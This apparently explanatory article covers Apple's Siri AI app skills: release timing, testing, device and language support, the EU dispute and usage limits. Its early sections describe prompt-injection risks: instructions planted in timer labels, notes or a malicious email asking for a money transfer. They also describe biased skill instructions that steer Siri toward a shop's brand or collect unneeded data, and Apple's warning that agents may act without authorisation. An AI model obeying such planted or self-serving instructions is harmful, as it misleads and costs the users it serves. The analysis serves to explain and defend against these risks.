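Even a tool that seems harmless can store text that causes trouble later. Apple points out that if Loose Leaf's tea-brewing timer accepts a label, an attacker could save instructions in the label for a later attack. The same could happen with a coach's notes, which Siri might save today and read again next month.

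The rules on when an app's tools are available also offer some protection. If a malicious email contains an instruction to transfer money, Siri should not be able to use a banking app's custom tools unless that app is already connected to the conversation. This protection is weaker when a request involves several apps, because more tools are available at once.

A skill could include a reminder to ignore any instructions in product reviews. This may help a little, but Siri may not follow it.

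### When a skill works against the user

The developer who writes a skill may have different interests from the user. Corner Pantry's skill could include an instruction to choose the shop's own brand unless the customer names another. This would be reasonable if the shop's brand were cheaper, but less so if the shop simply earned more from it. The skill could also instruct Siri to favour express delivery or ask for a phone number that the order does not require.

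Shops already promote their own products in their apps, but a customer may take Siri's choice for neutral advice. A confirmation would show the price of the oats, though the customer couldn't tell that Siri had passed over a cheaper packet.

A misleading skill description could do harm even before Siri loads the instructions. If Corner Pantry described its skill as suitable for "any question about food, health or shopping", Siri might choose it for a request that another app could handle better.

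Security flaws are common in public collections of skills for coding agents. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used an automated scanner to examine 31,132 skills from two marketplaces and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. A vulnerability can be accidental, but 5.2% of the skills had serious features that suggested malicious intent. Skills that included scripts were about twice as likely to have a vulnerability as those with only instructions.

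These figures are a poor guide to what Siri users will encounter. Siri does not appear to run scripts from a skill, and the skill comes inside an app instead of as a separate download from a stranger. Apple reviews apps before publishing them on the App Store and can remove any that turn out to be harmful. Changing a skill requires a new version of the app, so Apple can check later changes too.

App Store review may still miss a biased instruction. A reviewer who tests a skill by ordering oats and milk might see nothing wrong, because the instruction affects only certain products. Apple does not appear to have said how its reviewers will examine skill files. The files should be easy to read, since a typical skill may be no longer than a page, but it is harder to judge whether an instruction benefits the customer or the shop, particularly for a reviewer who doesn't know what the alternatives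 cost.

### John Ternus on more autonomous features

Apple announced skills in the same week that its new chief executive, John Ternus, urged caution. Ternus said that Apple wants Siri AI to offer agentic tools, but only once it can be sure users truly understand the risks, according to AppleInsider's *Siri AI will not get real chatbots until Apple can secure them* (2026), published on 3 November. The day before, he had suggested on a call with analysts that Siri would expand gradually (Prior, 2026, *Apple (NASDAQ: AAPL) CEO Ternus Privately Drives Siri Agent Push*). He had also told *Wired* in an interview, "We don't want to ship AI for AI's sake" (quoted in Blake, 2026, *Apple’s New CEO Isn’t Worried About Siri Falling Behind on AI*).

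Apple had already run into problems with other companies' agents. MacDailyNews' *Apple to tighten Mac prompts when AI agents seek full-disk access* (2026) reported that in early October, after complaints about Meta's Muse, Apple promised clearer warnings and extra controls for agents that ask for broad access to a Mac's files. A month later, AiSeek's *Apple warns AI agents are unpredictable* (2026) summarised a report in which Apple warned that agents might act without authorisation and that it might have limited control over those made by others.

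Ternus seems less patient in private. Prior cites Bloomberg's reporting that he has pressed Federighi to move faster and that Apple hopes to give Siri agentic features as early as 2027. Ternus may well want Apple to build these features quickly but release them only once they are safe.

His remarks do not conflict with the launch of skills if "agentic" means that an assistant keeps working on a standing task, such as tracking a refund or preparing a weekly summary. MacDailyNews' *Apple explores agentic AI for Siri so it can finish tasks* (2026), also based on Bloomberg's reporting, describes this kind of assistant. With a skill, Siri instead carries out a request that someone has just made, and that person is usually there to answer questions.

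In their June session, Apple's engineers used "agentic" more broadly, to describe apps that let Siri's model choose among the apps' actions. By that definition, Apple extended agentic features to any app on 3 November. But only developers can test custom tools and skills for now, which fits a gradual expansion.

Ternus's condition that users understand the risks will be harder to meet. Corner Pantry's customers may not know that the app contains a skill, and few people would guess that a calendar invitation could influence what Siri does. A confirmation covers only one action, and users learn little from it about why Siri chose that action.

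Standing tasks would also weaken the confirmations. A customer might ask Siri to buy oats whenever the price falls, and the price might fall at three in the morning. Siri would then have to wait for confirmation, and perhaps miss the offer, or rely on permission the customer gave weeks earlier.

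## Who can use app skills, and when?

As of early December 2026, only an app's developer and their team can use its skills. *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Apple will start accepting apps with custom actions and skills in the App Store in the spring. iOS 27.3 should bring other changes to Siri AI before then, probably in January.

### Testing during the preview

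During the preview, skills run only in development-signed builds and in builds for internal TestFlight testers. A build is a finished copy of an app. Developers make a development-signed build in Xcode and install it on devices they have registered with Apple. The build contains a list of those devices and won't open on any others.

TestFlight is Apple's service for sharing apps before release. A developer can have up to 100 internal testers, who are people added to the company's Apple account, and up to 10,000 external testers, who can be members of the public. External testers can't use skills during the preview.

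Morgan could therefore try `coaching-library` on a personal phone, but could not send it to a few hundred coaches who use Elite Hoops. One or two coaches could join as internal testers, though they would also get access to part of Morgan's developer account. A university could more easily add staff from its disability office. Including the students who need step-free routes would be harder, though their requests would be the most useful to test.

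Developers also have to keep the new code out of the version they sell. If Elite Hoops needs an urgent bug fix in January, Morgan will have to submit a version without the skill.

### January and spring

Apple released the second beta of iOS 27.3 on 16 November. *What's New in iOS 27.3 Beta 2* (Levytam, 2026) reports that the beta lets Siri use Health data and read a whole webpage in Safari, and that it introduces daily usage limits. So Siri is still changing while developers test their apps with it.

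| Date | What happens | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2026 | First 27.3 betas, with the Developer Preview | Developers and their internal testers |
| 16 November 2026 | Second beta of iOS 27.3 | Developers and their internal testers |
| January 2027 (expected) | Final iOS 27.3, with custom display of app information in Siri | Anyone with a supported device |
| Spring 2027 | App Store submissions open for tools and skills | Users, once Apple has approved the apps |

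The January date is Voorhees' estimate, based on when Apple has released similar updates. Apple had given no date by 18 November, according to Gizchina's *Siri AI Gets a Daily Limit in iOS 27.3 Beta* (2026).

In January, Corner Pantry could change how its products look in Siri's answers, but its customers could not yet use the `grocery-orders` skill. Apple's own skills are already in the beta, so they will probably reach users first.

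Even in the spring, skills won't reach everyone on the same day, because Apple has to review each app and users then have to install the new version. Users will presumably also need iOS 27.3 or later, since Siri can't load skills in earlier versions.

### Devices, languages and ages

The Developer Preview covers the iPhone, iPad, Mac and Vision Pro. Apple's notice, which Tsai quotes, does not include the Apple Watch or Apple TV, although both have 27.3 betas.

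A device must also support Apple Intelligence, which on the iPhone means an iPhone 15 Pro or later. When Apple launched Apple Intelligence in 2024, it required an M1 chip or later on the Mac and on most iPads. According to Gubarenko's notes, Apple's engineers said skills have no extra limits on older supported devices. This makes sense because Apple's servers do the demanding work. AI features inside apps may still run less well on an iPhone 15 Pro than on a newer phone, because they can use a model on the device.

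In July, Thurrott's *Apple Releases First Public Beta for iOS 27, macOS 27, and More* reported that Siri AI worked only in English and had a waiting list. In November, Tsai's blog reported that Siri AI was adding languages. Apple Intelligence as a whole supports many more, including French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Korean, according to iPhone in Canada's *Apple Details Siri AI Rollout, Beta Access and Regional Restrictions* (2026). That list, from June, does not show which languages Siri AI understands, so developers should check this before they translate a skill or its tool descriptions.

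App skills may also have an age limit. Apple's usage terms say that some features may have age restrictions, which can vary by region and change at any time, but they give no specific age. This could matter if an app like Elite Hoops also let young players ask Siri about their own drills.

Many people will therefore have the app but not the skill. An App Shortcut is worth keeping for them because it also works with the older Siri.

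### The dispute in the European Union

People in the EU cannot use Siri AI on an iPhone or iPad. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), a statement from 8 June, Apple blames the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 law that makes the largest technology companies open parts of their products to competitors.

Apple says EU regulators believe it must immediately give any other virtual assistant direct access to users' private data and control over their apps if it offers Siri AI in the EU. Apple argues that an attacker could hijack such an assistant to steal passwords and photos or change files. Prompt injection makes this a serious concern, but it is a danger for Siri too.

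Apple proposed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, that would let other assistants safely use the same features as Siri AI. It wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU while phasing in this system over 18 months. Apple says the European Commission, which enforces the DMA, rejected this plan and all its other proposals.

Apple's statement describes the Commission's position without quoting it, and Apple has an interest in the outcome, so the law itself is a better guide to the disagreement. Article 6(7) requires Apple to give competitors free access to the same operating system features that its own services use. It also allows Apple to take measures to protect the system if they are strictly necessary and proportionate and Apple can justify them.

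Under Apple's plan, Siri AI could have had some features up to 18 months before its competitors. Apple makes a good case against unrestricted access on security grounds, but its statement does not explain why the safer alternative would take 18 months. The statement also gives no date for Siri AI on EU iPhones and iPads.

Siri AI is available in the EU on the Mac and Vision Pro, probably because the Commission applied these duties to iOS in 2023 and iPadOS in 2024, but not to macOS or visionOS. EU users can't have Siri AI on the Apple Watch, because the watch needs a paired iPhone that has it.

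The restriction applies to developers too, even if all their customers live in the United States. In *Supported end-to-end testing route for EU-based developers targeting Siri AI*, a developer asked Apple for a legitimate way to test, such as remote access to devices or a controlled testing mode.

Apple's November notice invited "any developer" to take part in the preview. Rui Carmo, who writes the blog Tao of Mac and had no hope of using Siri AI on iOS in the EU, called this "vaguely insulting and highly disingenuous". Tsai, who quotes Carmo, put "All" in quotation marks in the title of his own post.

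Carmo's complaint is fair about the iPhone, but developers in the EU who also make a Mac app can test their tools and skills on the Mac. Testing there should reveal many problems with descriptions and instructions, though not how the app behaves on a locked phone.

### Usage limits and charges

In September, Apple announced that it would limit the use of AI features that depend on its servers and offer more access for a fee. It gave details in November. Siri AI is free up to a daily limit, according to the new support page quoted in *Limits Coming to Apple Intelligence and Siri AI for Those Without iCloud+* (Hackett, 2026). From version 27.3, people with larger plans for iCloud+, Apple's paid online storage, get a higher limit.

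Each device has its own allowance, which resets at midnight local time. Once it runs out, the device draws on the extra allowance from the user's iCloud+ plan, which family members can share. Apple has not raised the price of the plans. In the United States, the cheapest plan that increases the limit costs $2.99 a month. Apple doesn't offer the increase in the UK, so a user there who reaches the limit has to wait until midnight.

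Apple calls the free limit "generous" but has not published it. *How Siri AI's Daily Limits Work in iOS 27.3* (Levytam, 2026) reports a base allowance of 20 tokens per device in the second beta. These can't be the tokens that make up a model's text, because 20 of those would barely cover one short request. *Siri AI daily limits could plunge by up to 94%* (Chawake, 2026) describes the allowance as 20 requests, down from 320. The table shows what each plan would provide if the figure of 20 is right.

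| Plan | Apple's limit | Daily total if the free allowance is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Free or 50 GB | Standard | 20 |
| 200 GB | Up to 2 times standard | Up to 40 |
| 2 TB | Up to 5 times standard | Up to 100 |
| 6 TB | Up to 10 times standard | Up to 200 |
| 12 TB | Up to 20 times standard | Up to 400 |

How much a customer can do with a skill each day depends heavily on whether Apple counts whole requests or individual tool calls. If each request uses one token, a Corner Pantry customer could place 20 orders a day, which is plenty. If each tool call uses one, the customer could place the nine-call order for oats, milk and bananas only twice a day, and could not complete the 31-call weekly shop at all. With tools that accept lists, either order would take five calls, so the customer could place four a day. Apple says that limits may depend on a request's complexity, so assuming one token per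 request may be too optimistic.

Simple requests will still work after a user reaches the daily limit. Viticci quotes Apple's examples in *Apple Details Siri AI Daily Usage Limits for 2027*. Siri will still text Mark the address of a party if the user includes the address in the request, but it won't look up the address and work out when to leave until the limit resets or the user upgrades.

Apple does not mention custom tools in these examples, but the tools depend on its servers, so Siri will probably treat requests that use them as advanced. A student who had used up the day's allowance might then be unable to ask Siri for help on the stairs, which is another reason for the campus app to have an ordinary help button.

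At the lab on 5 November, a developer asked whether usage limits and Siri Evaluations were tied to the developer or the user. The engineers had no definite answer and suggested asking on Apple's forum. The support page, published later that month, partly answers the question. Each device has its own limit, so a customer's requests should count against the customer's allowance, however many people use the app.

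It is less clear whether test runs count as requests. If they do, a developer who runs 20 test requests 20 times each, on one device with a daily allowance of 20, would need 20 days to finish all 400 runs. Apple's usage terms also let it restrict "automated" use that it considers unreasonable. It would be odd for Apple to penalise developers for using its own test system, but those planning large tests should ask Apple first.

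Apple has announced charges for users who want more access, but no fee for developers who offer tools or skills. Its terms let it change the limits at any time and suspend or remove a feature without notice, so a company should not make Siri the only way to place an order.

### Should developers start now?

A developer whose app fits one of Apple's schemas has little reason to wait, because apps can already use schemas in the public version of Siri AI and their users can benefit before the spring.

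How soon other apps can support app skills depends largely on what their developers have already built. Morgan could start testing soon, because Elite Hoops already has App Intents to mark as tools. A developer whose app has no App Intents would have to write them first. That work can be useful sooner, because people can use the actions in Shortcuts even if Apple delays app skills.

Testing takes several rounds, so the best reason to start now is to have months for it before submissions open. Developers who do can also report problems while Apple is still working on the design. Borum's request for Siri-only actions, for example, would be easier to grant now than after thousands of apps have adopted the system.

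Developers also have good reasons to wait. Customers can't use an app's skills before the spring, and Apple may change the system before then. A small team might do better to spend the winter on features all its users can use, especially if many of them live in the EU or own older iPhones. Apple may also be planning larger changes. Pandey (2026) reports in *Apple wants to turn Siri into your personal AI agent* that the company has advertised jobs to work on an agent that completes complex tasks for the user.

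A sensible compromise is to start with three or four tools that people would use often, and to write a skill only for requests that still fail in tests. Corner Pantry might find that Siri orders groceries well without a skill but often picks the wrong milk. Its first skill could then be a few sentences about choosing between similar products.
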